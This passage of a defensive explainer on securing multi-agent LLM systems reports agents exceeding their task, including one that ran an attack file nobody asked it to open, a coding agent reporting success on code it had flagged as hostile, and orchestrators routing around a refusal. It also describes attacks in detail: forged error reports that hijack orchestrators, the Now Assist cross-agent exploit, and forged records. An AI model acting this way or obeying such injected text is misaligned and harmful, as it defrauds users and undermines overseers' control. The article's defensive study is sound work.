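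The attack exploits error reports, which an orchestrator needs to recover from real errors. The models cannot reliably tell a real report from a counterfeit one. The thief at the support desk could use the same method by wording the letter as a notice that a refund to the old account had bounced. If the mail reader reports a failed refund, the orchestrator may conclude that the shop's own payment failed and issue the refund again, to the account in the letter.

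The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. They ran AutoGen with three kinds of coordination. Magentic-One has a central orchestrator that keeps a written ledger of the task, Selector has a similar orchestrator without the ledger, and Round Robin gives the agents turns in a fixed order. In the main test, a web page led the system to download and run a file that would have given the attacker control of the user's computer. The researchers tested each combination of framework and model with two wordings of the user's request and three styles of false error, ten times each.

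| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average | Earlier injection attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | – |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 0% |

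The reported averages run from 45 to 64 per cent, and GPT-4o mini under Round Robin ran the hostile file every time. The averages are rough, since those for AutoGen and MetaGPT are lower than the plain means of the rows (77 per cent for Round Robin). Round Robin was vulnerable even though it has no orchestrator to mislead about whose turn comes next. A fixed order of turns restricts agents much less than a fixed plan, since each agent still chose its own actions after seeing part of what the others had done.

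Three older templates for planted instructions almost never worked on the same systems. When a user directly asked for such a connection, GPT-4o never opened one and GPT-4o mini did so 6 per cent of the time, yet their rates in the table run from 43 to 100 per cent. The Gemini models complied with roughly four in ten direct requests.

These comparisons show that a model's refusals in ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a system built on it will behave. They don't show how much the handoff between agents contributed to the gap. The baselines were harmless tasks, direct requests and the older templates. None of them gave the new false errors to a single agent holding all the tools, so some of the gap may come from a better-written attack.

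The attack still worked when it was delivered in other ways, though its success rate changed. Using a screenshot of the hostile page, which left no text for a filter to scan, it succeeded in about 27 to 36 per cent of attempts on AutoGen. On CrewAI, the researchers also tried to steal personal data and succeeded in 3 to 65 per cent of attempts, depending on the models and the source of the hostile text.

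In several runs, an agent warned that code was dangerous and the system ran it anyway. When AutoGen's coding agent refused to write malicious code, the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In CrewAI, a coding agent put warnings beside the hostile code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In another run, an AutoGen system finished a harmless task, then explored its working folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

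An agent's refusal protects a system only if something makes it final. An orchestrator built to work around obstacles can respond to a refusal by turning to another agent, which may not be told that the first one refused.

### Whether models obey a fellow agent more readily than a user

One explanation for such results is that models scrutinize requests from other agents less than requests from people. *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 17 models, including some from the GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 families. Each model received a command that would install malware. Seven models ran it when it came from the user, nine when it was hidden in a document the agent retrieved, and 14 when it came from another agent.

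Of the ten models that refused the user, eight obeyed the peer agent. The paper's summary table lists one more model as refusing the user, which would make the count nine of eleven. Only Claude 4 Sonnet and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model refused both. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the user but not the peer.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy. Their design can't quite establish this, because more than the sender changed between tests. When the request came from a user, the researchers gave the model the text of an infected document and asked it to judge whether anything in it was malicious before running it. When the request came from a peer, the model had standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations, and the researchers didn't ask it for a judgment. A model might well be more suspicious in the first situation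 regardless of the sender.

A later version of the paper strengthens this doubt. It tests 18 models with several wordings of the attack, and the gap almost disappears, with 17 models obeying the direct request and all 18 obeying the peer. Zhu and colleagues varied cues about the sender's identity in a controlled test on three models and found that the cues did not uniformly make models more likely to choose a protected action. Some models may defer to colleagues, but builders shouldn't assume that a model will or won't. The argument against trusting a message because of its sender holds in either case, since even a model that treated all senders alike would pass on the thief's account number.

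The later version also reports that the peer's request failed on all three models tested when the second agent had only a narrow network tool, because the agent took from the message only the address that the tool needed. When the researchers substituted a tool whose options allowed it to run other commands, the attack succeeded on all three.

### What happens with 2026 models

Triedman and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their success rates should not be read as estimates for current products. Paul and Nandy's paper is from 2026, but it used models of the same generation. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) is the closest test on current models. It tested whether the coding products Claude Code and Codex would accept forged records as genuine, but did not try to make them run hostile code.

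The researchers filled a folder with records about invented facts and added forgeries that each contradicted a genuine record. A careful reader could detect the forgeries because each was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. A strong model either searched the folder itself or had to send a cheaper sub-agent to do it. In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, for which the forgery led to a wrong answer.

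| Product and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Cheaper model reads alone | Strong model delegates to the cheaper one | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note from a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, note from a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model did no harm, so the handoff alone doesn't explain the errors. The strong model was misled when a weaker model read for it. The paper's title overstates this a little, because in the middle row the strong model prevented nearly half of the weaker model's errors.

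Wang and Mannby built these forgeries so that careful readers would catch them, but strong models still miss some. When the forgery was a simple notice of correction, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it for 172 of 180 facts with no sub-agent involved. The attack did not transfer to a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with one quick search.

Explicit instructions to the agent reading the text failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them, which suggests that current models have become better at resisting text that looks like a command. The forgeries that succeeded contained no commands and looked like ordinary records.

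### Why a summary does not clean the text

Hostile text in a letter can influence what the mail reader's summary contains, because the model that writes the summary has read the letter. The orchestrator sees only this short report in the mail reader's own words, so an attack that depends on exact wording or invisible characters may well not survive the rewriting, but the mail reader is still not a reliable filter.

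A faithful summary of an untrusted email can be as dangerous as the email itself. If a customer asks for a refund to a new account, a good summary includes the account because the next agent needs it. If the request is fraudulent, that same detail makes the attack work, and the mail-reading agent could remove it only by writing a bad summary.

Text can also influence an agent without giving it orders. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this *judgment manipulation*. An agent that evaluates a submitted paper must let the paper affect its verdict, and a dishonest author can exploit this even if the agent never mistakes a sentence in the paper for a command. A support agent must likewise let a customer's letter affect whether it finds the complaint sound. Removing everything that looks like an instruction would not remove this influence.

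A summary often omits details that would have aroused suspicion. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out their missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. The answer was wrong in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left it out. Wang and Mannby caution that this is a correlation, and they found no such pattern for the archivist's note, so the missing warning is probably only part of the explanation.

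Whether a model accepts a forged report also depends on how the report arrives. Another test sent models the same forged report, byte for byte, by different routes. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer. Orchestrators usually receive summaries as tool results, the route by which models accepted the forgery more often.

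Even a stronger model later in the chain can do little to correct an error in a report if it can't see the source. In simulated chains, an attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to another agent that saw neither the attack nor the source. The receiving agent repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, even when it was Opus 5 or GPT-5.5. When the researchers also gave it the genuine source, it made no errors in 780 trials.

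Passing the original along with the summary is therefore good practice when a genuine record exists. In the support desk example, though, the original is the thief's letter. Sending it to the orchestrator would usefully show that the account number came from a customer, but it would also expose the orchestrator to everything else the thief wrote, and the letter would not prove who owned the account.

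Warnings may help too. In a small test in Wang and Mannby's real set-up, telling the agent that the files might be unreliable cut errors from 15 in 40 runs to one. But in Lan and colleagues' test of planted web text, two-thirds of the attacks still worked despite a warning, so the benefit evidently varies widely with the model and the attack.

### A ticket that recruited a stronger agent

The security firm AppOmni documented a case in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product that companies use to handle support tickets and other records. Its agents can enlist one another when they cannot finish a task alone. An agent can be enlisted if the underlying model supports the feature, the agent is on the same team as the one seeking help, and its settings mark it as discoverable. All three conditions held by default, and the product put agents deployed to the same channel into one team, often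 without their owners noticing.

Security researcher Aaron Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then filed a ticket from an account that could not read other people's tickets. In the description, he asked for the contents of a ticket he had no right to see. When the administrator had the first agent process his ticket, it invoked the second agent, which copied the restricted text into Costello's ticket, where he could read it. In other tests, he obtained administrator rights for an ordinary account and had the agents email records to an outside address.

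ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout but did not stop the attack. The access controls did not stop it either, because by default the agents act with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, here the administrator. This is the confused deputy problem in its broader sense, with an added step. The agent reading the ticket lacked the tools to do harm, so it used another agent that had them.

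ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025), which covered the research that November, quotes him as calling the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about them. However, its main advice requires only a change of settings. It recommends that owners require human approval for tools that change records or send mail, and divide agents into separate teams, each containing only those its task needs.

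### Following every path from an outside source

Separating the teams works because it removes routes along which text can travel, and a builder can look for such routes before deploying anything. Triedman and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with agents as nodes and the connections between them as arrows. The same kind of drawing, combined with the inventory of each agent, shows what an outsider's text can reach:

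1. Draw a node for each agent, and one for each store that agents both write to and read from, such as a memory, a shared folder or a ticket.
2. Draw an arrow wherever text can pass from one node to another. Include replies, error reports and any shared history of the conversation.
3. Mark every source that an outsider can write to, and draw an arrow from it to each agent that can read it.
4. Starting at each source, follow the arrows as far as they go, and combine the access of all the agents along each path.

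The arrows should show what the software permits, even if the designer didn't intend it. Costello's two agents shared no planned workflow, and the AutoGen system that explored its folder opened a file no one had asked it to open.

For a path $\pi$ that starts at an outside source and passes through agents $A_1, \dots, A_k$, the combined access is

$$P(\pi) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} P(A_i), \qquad E(\pi) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} E(A_i), \qquad C(\pi) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} C(A_i)$$

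where $P(A_i)$ is the private data agent $A_i$ can read, $E(A_i)$ the ways it can send data out, and $C(A_i)$ the things it can change. The path already begins with untrusted content, so it completes the lethal trifecta if neither $P(\pi)$ nor $E(\pi)$ is empty. If $C(\pi)$ contains anything that matters, an outsider may be able to do damage without stealing data.

This test can overstate the risk, because theft also requires a route for the private data to reach the agent that can send it out. No such route exists if that agent comes first on the path and receives nothing back from the agent with the data. Such one-way arrangements are uncommon, though, because an agent that assigns work normally gets a report in return.

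At the support desk, the path to trace runs from a customer's letter to the mail reader, then to the orchestrator, and finally to the account agent.

| Path so far | Form in which the outsider's text arrives | Private data within reach | Ways out | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Letter | Personal details in the mail | None | Nothing |
| Mail reader → orchestrator | Report | The same | None | Nothing directly |
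| Mail reader → orchestrator → account agent | Task | Also orders and payment references | Mail to customers | Refunds |

The last row completes the trifecta. A thief could quote somebody else's order number and ask for the order details to be sent to a new email address. The mail reader would report the request, and the orchestrator would assign it to the account agent, which would look up the order and send the mail. The fraudulent refund takes the same path.

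Tracing shows where text can go but doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed. In a large system, outside text may be able to reach nearly everything, since a single orchestrator often connects all the agents. Tracing then helps mainly with deciding which connections between agents to remove or narrow, unless the software also labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as the data moves.

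The mail reader has to send something to the orchestrator, but the shop could use ordinary software to limit this to an order number and a type of complaint from a fixed list. The thief's account number would then never reach the orchestrator, though the thief could still choose which order to complain about and start a refund to the account already on file. Customers who really had changed banks, or whose problem was not on the list, would need another way to tell the shop. If the shop lets the mail reader write free text for these customers, the thief's account number can travel the whole path again.

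## Checking each action outside the model

The thief's account number does no harm until the account agent calls the refund tool. Ordinary software carries out that call, so the shop can add a check there that doesn't depend on how any of the three models interpreted its input.

### Having a tool and making a particular call

Agent frameworks usually let a developer decide which tools each agent has. Mellafe Zuvic calls this *capability gating*, using "capability" loosely to mean an available tool. Hardy uses the word for a reference to one particular resource. The shop's mail reader can't pay anyone because the shop never gave it the refund tool.

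*Per-call authorization* uses the actual values in a single call to decide, for example, whether this agent may refund this amount on this order to this account. Checking only the form of the arguments is not enough, because that can reject a refund of "forty" pounds but not a refund to the thief's account, whose number has the same form as any customer's.

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited fixed versions of the public code for three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three had software that checks the concrete values in every call before the tool runs and refuses the call when it can't decide.

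LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but that code cannot block the call. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the kinds of action available and the scope of the access key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies.

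To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal execution path ran the call on a mock payment system. No model took part, so the demonstration shows only what the framework does after a model issues a harmful call.

*Delegation Without Trust* reports the same gap in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, based on running LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but the two studies reached their overlapping result on LangGraph independently. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. The findings matter to builders who assume that their framework already has an authorization system.

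### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a short program that sits between the model and its tools. It receives the proposed call, some trusted facts about the session and a policy that the operator wrote beforehand. It then works through these steps:

1. **Tool.** Deny the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. **Values.** For each argument that the policy restricts, deny the call unless the value is on that argument's allowlist.
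3. **Amount.** If the tool moves money, deny the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. **Replay key.** If the policy requires a replay key for the tool, deny the call when the session has none. The key identifies one intended action, so that the payment service can recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. **Default.** Allow a call that has passed every step, and deny it if the check itself runs into an error.

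For a refund, where every step applies, this amounts to

$$\text{allow}(c) \iff t \in P \;\wedge\; \big(\forall k:\ c_k \in A_k\big) \;\wedge\; 0 \le m \le M \;\wedge\; \text{a replay key is present}$$

where $t$ is the tool that call $c$ names, $P$ the tools in the policy, $c_k$ the value of a restricted argument $k$, $A_k$ its allowlist, $m$ the amount and $M$ the ceiling.

In an early prototype, the amount check rejected any refund greater than the ceiling. A refund of NaN ("not a number"), a special numeric value, passed because NaN is not greater than anything. The current version accepts only amounts within the allowed range, so it rejects NaN.

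The replay key has to come from trusted software. If the model supplied it, a confused agent could generate a new key for each repetition. ScopeGate checks only that the key exists, so the payment service still has to reject duplicates.

Suppose now that the kettle cost £40 and the customer paid by card. The account agent could propose either of these refunds:

| Check | £40 to the customer's card | £40 to the attacker's account |
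|---|---|---|
| Does the policy list the refund tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the destination on the list for this order? | Yes, this card paid for it | No, so the gate denies the call |
| Is the amount between £0 and £40? | Yes | Not reached |
| Is there a replay key for this refund? | Yes | Not reached |
| Result | The refund goes through | The refund tool never runs |

The account agent may treat both requests as equally legitimate. The gate does not take the letter as input, so a more persuasive letter would not change the result.

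The words "for this order" in the table go beyond ScopeGate's published algorithm, which gives each argument one fixed list. A fixed list suits a merchant with a single payout account. If the shop put every customer's card on one list, a dishonest customer could have somebody else's order refunded to their own card, and every check would pass. The shop needs a rule that looks up the order and permits only the card that paid for it. The ceiling should be the price of the order minus anything the shop has already refunded.

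ScopeGate also does not check any argument that the policy leaves unrestricted. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for such policies and a checker with machine-verified proofs, but acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy.

A simpler fix is to take the choice away from the model. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a service that grants employees access to company systems. The service reads the approved account and access level from the workflow's own record and ignores the agent's version of them. Similarly, the shop's refund tool could accept only an order number and look up the card itself, which would leave no field for the thief's account number.

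In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate denied all 48 prepared attacks. It also denied all 29 unauthorised calls in a 40-round run in which the attacking model received the reason each earlier attempt had failed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten harmless calls. These counts cover only the attacks tried.

### Why the policy must never come from model output

The thief's letter can change the account number the model proposes, but not the list ScopeGate checks it against. If a model wrote the list, the letter might change both, and ScopeGate would then compare the thief's number with itself.

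This can happen indirectly. Suppose the account agent could also update customers' payment details. The thief would first ask it to change the bank account on file and then ask for the refund. The refund would pass because the earlier call had changed the record the check reads. Mellafe Zuvic therefore forbids any policy element that comes from model output at any stage, including policies drafted in advance, values loaded at the start of a session, and later updates. The policy must also stay fixed throughout the conversation.

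*ToolFence* (2026) is less strict. It uses a separate model to draft the rules for each task, so the operator doesn't have to foresee every task. That model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so planted text can't reach it, and trusted software overwrites some of its answers so that it can't widen its own authority. It may still misunderstand the request, and the design would fail with a model that somebody had sabotaged in training, a case Mellafe Zuvic's rule is meant to cover.

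That trade-off looks reasonable for a personal assistant whose user is trustworthy. It is less useful for the support desk, where the details of the task arrive in the customer's letter, which the rule-writing model must not see.

*AgentCap* (2026) checks where each value came from. It rejects a protected argument if only untrusted content supports it, but accepts the same value if it also appears in trusted context. The customer's card would pass even if the letter mentioned it, because it is also in the order record. The thief's account number would fail because it appears only in the letter.

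### Credentials that narrow at each handoff

A gate on the refund tool protects refunds, but the account agent can also open records and send mail. If the agent uses the shop's general login, the services behind those tools will accept almost any request. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore proposes that the builder assume an attacker dictates everything the model writes, and still ensure that the agent cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it.

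The paper meets this standard with signed tokens, which a separate program called the broker issues and checks. The first token comes from a person's login. When an agent delegates part of its task, the broker creates a new token that covers only that part, works only for the receiving agent, and soon expires. Every tool call goes through the broker, which compares the requested action with the token and records the chain of delegation. Cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it.

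If $R_0$ is the set of actions the person granted and $R_i$ the set that the $i$-th agent in the chain may take, then

$$R_0 \supseteq R_1 \supseteq R_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

and no agent can add to its set, because altering a token requires the broker's secret key.

The paper measured how much an attacker could reach through one compromised sub-agent in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a sub-agent that inherited the full credential could take all 8,100 actions, while one with narrowed tokens could take an average of 1.5. That average is low mostly because the delegated tasks were small, as the paper notes. For a builder, the more useful result is that the reach stays the same when the company adds more systems.

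The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds. A stolen token worked if the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to, so the design relies on strong proof of each agent's identity. These tests involved no language model, and nobody has yet connected the broker to the frameworks examined in the paper.

Parts of this exist as standards. Biometric Update points to OAuth Token Exchange, which lets an agent act for a user while the record shows both identities, and to Rich Authorization Requests, which let a request name one action on one resource. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) objects that the OAuth login in the Model Context Protocol can determine whether a user may use a server, but not whether an operation triggered by a prompt should access a particular resource. Semgrep proposes single-task tokens that an agent would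 narrow further before passing them on.

The support desk has to decide whose rights such a token should carry. Anyone can send an email, so an email gives the shop no login from which to derive the token. If customers had to sign in to complain, the shop could derive the token from that login and limit it to the customer's own orders. If a thief then quoted somebody else's order number, the agent couldn't act on that order. The ServiceNow agents that Costello attacked carried the administrator's rights instead.

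A narrowed token, like a capability, can't show whether anyone wanted the action it permits. *Delegation Without Trust* lists the confused deputy among the threats its broker blocks, but the broker can only check an action against a token. If the orchestrator requested a token to refund the order to the account in the letter, the token could name the thief's account.

### What a person can add

Any rule the shop writes in advance will reject some honest requests. For example, a customer whose card account has closed needs the money sent somewhere else. An employee can look into the case and phone the customer, but the employee also has to know what the pending tool call will do, and in many systems the agent provides that description.

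*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks containing planted attacks. The agent described the call its user wanted but requested the attacker's call instead. When the approval card showed the agent's description, the attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time. When trusted software filled in the card from the actual call, the attack succeeded 3 per cent of the time, in every case through actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval.

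The accurate card still included the agent's explanation, and when the approver believed it, the attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time, as before. Removing the explanation cut this to 5 per cent. The approvers appear to be modelled rather than real people, so the figures give the attack's success rate for each way of reading a card but don't measure how often people read cards that way.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the final request looks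 wrong.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

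Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the last two interfaces differed by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline. Even with the best interface, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one attack in a thousand refunds will probably be less alert.

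Frequent prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. The shop should therefore let the gate handle ordinary refunds and send only the exceptions to an employee.

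An approval must also apply to the exact call that runs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties each confirmation to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. Biometric Update adds that the approval record is worthless if the agent can press the approve button itself. It recommends requiring a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, for risky actions.

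At the support desk, an approval card that reads "Refund the customer's damaged kettle to their updated account" summarizes the thief's email accurately but doesn't give the employee enough information to approve the refund. The card should show the amount and the full account number, and state that the number came from an email and that this account did not pay for the order. The employee still can't tell who owns the account, but knows what to check.

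### A pipeline whose reviewer fails

Because people are slow and get tired, a builder may want to have another model approve actions. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that reviewer fails. In their system, a Supervisor written in ordinary code sends a task to a Researcher that retrieves information, a Validator that reviews it, and an Executor that acts on a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds.

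With authorization switched on, the Executor required a signed, single-use token tied to the task and checked the action and its resources against a separate policy before acting.

Safin and colleagues measured the reviewer and the final action separately:

$$\text{unsafe action rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe tasks executed}}{\text{all unsafe tasks}}, \qquad \text{judgment bypass rate} = \frac{\text{attacked unsafe tasks that got past review}}{\text{all attacked unsafe tasks}}$$

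They also counted how many safe tasks the system blocked. In one attack, a compromised Validator forged approvals. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a claim that the task already had approval.

| Attack | Authorization | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
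| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

To test whether the Executor could withstand a compromised Validator, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything without calling a model. Authorization stopped every unsafe action. The Validator's 100 per cent bypass rate results from this setup and does not measure how easily Validators fail.

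The researchers then tested the token and the policy separately against an attacker who held the signing key. The signature check alone gave the same result as no defence, because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. With the policy check alone, the Executor stopped everything the full system had stopped. This comparison used a single seed and did not test attackers without the key, against whom a signature is still useful.

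The result also depends on a correct policy. In the main experiment, the policy copied the labels the researchers used to judge the tasks, so the Executor was given the correct answers. They repeated the test with a hand-written list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels. The list matched the labels on all 60 tasks, and no unsafe action got through. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, so a real company should not expect a perfect match.

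The forged approval in a document never led to an unsafe action, even without authorization, because the Validator treated it as suspicious. But the Validator then also rejected about half of the legitimate tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded. The rejection rate was lower with authorization on, but this is probably chance, since authorization can only block actions and the ranges across seeds overlap.

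Adding a model call that removed such claims before review cut the share of legitimate tasks that were blocked from 49.1 to 7.4 per cent. The Validator then approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor stopped them. The forgery was conspicuous, and a subtler one might have caused the Validator to err more often. All the results come from one model in one pipeline.

### What these checks cannot catch

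A policy check can work perfectly and still let an outsider control something important. Rajani and colleagues' definition helps find such cases. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each protected item, the attacker cannot affect the item's final value or could have written that value directly, using only their own rights.

If $v_r(a)$ is the final value of protected item $r$ when the attacker does $a$, the condition is

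$$\forall r, a:\quad \big(\forall a':\ v_r(a') = v_r(a)\big)\ \ \lor\ \ \big(\text{the attacker alone could set } r \text{ to } v_r(a)\big)$$

The definition suits language models because it doesn't mention what the deputy believed or intended. For the support desk, the protected items include the shop's outgoing payments. The thief's letter affects where a payment goes, and the thief couldn't have made the payment directly, so both conditions fail.

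Three of their examples separate the ways in which an attacker can exert this influence:

| Example | What the attacker controls | Do capabilities stop it? | An agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Which item the deputy writes to | Yes | A letter names another customer's order, and the agent changes its delivery address |
| Value | What the deputy writes to a fixed item | No | The agent enters the letter's account number in a refund |
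| Branch | Which of two permitted values the deputy writes | No | The letter's complaint decides whether the agent issues a refund |

Capabilities stop the compiler attack because attackers can't pass on a reference they aren't entitled to hold. A support desk built this way would require the sender to present a capability for the order, which a stranger wouldn't have.

In the value example, the deputy already has permission to write to the protected item, and it copies into that item whatever it finds in a place the attacker can change. In the branch example, the attacker controls only a yes or no that determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42. Capabilities don't help in either case, because the attacker never needs to obtain or pass on a reference to the protected item.

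The thief's refund differs from the compiler example, although the thief does name an account. The thief owns that account and could legitimately supply a capability to it, but has no right to decide where the shop's money goes. The account agent provides that right.

Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack only under severe restrictions. Neither the deputy's code nor the memory it starts with may contain a reference to a protected item, except in code the programmer has deliberately exempted. They admit that these restrictions rule out almost all practical programs. The restrictions would also rule out the account agent, which needs the right to issue refunds to do its job.

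ScopeGate's allowlists stop the value attack when the operator can list the permitted values, as with the card that paid for an order. They can't do this for the body of an email, and an attacker may still choose any amount below the ceiling. The branch attack passes every check because the refund is permitted, the amount and card are right, and the gate can't detect that the kettle was never cracked. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) make the same point about designs that allow a planning model to receive only very short answers from untrusted pages, where a single bit can be enough to send the planner down the attacker's path.

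Rajani and colleagues found that software can stop the value attack by tracking whose data went into each value. If it also tracks whose data influenced each branch, it prevents all confused deputy attacks, without restrictions on the program. Full tracking is less flexible, however, because it also halts some harmless programs. At the support desk, it would halt every refund prompted by a customer's letter, including legitimate ones.

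### Endorsement

Some services need to let outsiders influence a protected action. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler example, the user's bill depends on the program the user submits. The user can therefore affect the billing file without having the right to write to it, which counts as an attack under their basic definition. Their revised definition excludes code that the programmer has marked as *endorsed*, such as the billing code. Endorsing code means deliberately letting untrusted data influence a protected action in a limited way.

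Marking the billing code as exempt is safe only if the code always computes a proper charge, whatever program the user submits.

Seip and colleagues apply a stricter principle, *robust endorsement*, to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The value being checked can match or fail to match the expected value, but it must not influence the expected value or how the check works. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that hasn't been given the post works out the expected name from trusted sources, such as the planning model's own knowledge, and ordinary code compares the two names. Asking a second model whether the name in the post looks right would not be robust, because an attacker could word the name to persuade that model to accept it.

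They tested this on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaced a correct value with a plausible one, such as a colleague's email address with a lookalike. With Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6 per cent of the tasks when the agent was unprotected, and on none when it was protected. Protection reduced completion of a small set of harmless tasks from 58.3 to 30.6 per cent, partly because the system also hides untrusted parts of the screen from the planner. Some values have no independent source, as when a user wants a laptop with a feature that only the seller describes.

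The shop could let a letter start a refund if the order exists, arrived within the past 30 days and has not already been refunded, with the money always going to the card used to pay. A dishonest customer could still keep a working kettle and get £40 back. The shop would knowingly accept that loss, and no letter could make it larger than the price of the order.

For a new bank account, the expected account number has to come from a source the letter's sender can't control. The shop could ask the customer to sign in and enter the account number, then use software to compare it with the destination in the refund call. Alternatively, an employee could phone the customer on the number already on file. If the employee used a phone number from the letter, a thief could answer and confirm their own account.

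What triggers an endorsement also matters. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agents in which a value stays untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the endorsement would run. The shop should therefore apply its comparison to every refund as a fixed rule. If the orchestrator could choose when to endorse a value, a persuasive letter could determine that choice.

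The software can check a refund by comparing its destination with the order record, regardless of where the destination came from. It can't check an email to a customer this way, because the shop has no list of permitted texts. Once the orchestrator has reworded a stranger's request, software can recognise the stranger's influence on the email only if something recorded that influence along the way.

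## Choosing whether trust attaches to agents, messages or data items

The support desk's software can attach its record of outside influence to each agent, to each message the agents exchange, or to each piece of data, such as an account number. This choice determines how much legitimate work the desk can still do after a stranger writes to it.

The same case can test all three. A message contains a real order number, a complaint that the kettle arrived cracked, and the thief's request to pay the £40 into a new bank account. The shop's order record shows the price and the card used to pay. The shop already allows a message to start a refund to that card, so the desk should return £40 to the card, send nothing to the new account, and reply to the customer.

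### Trust attached to agents

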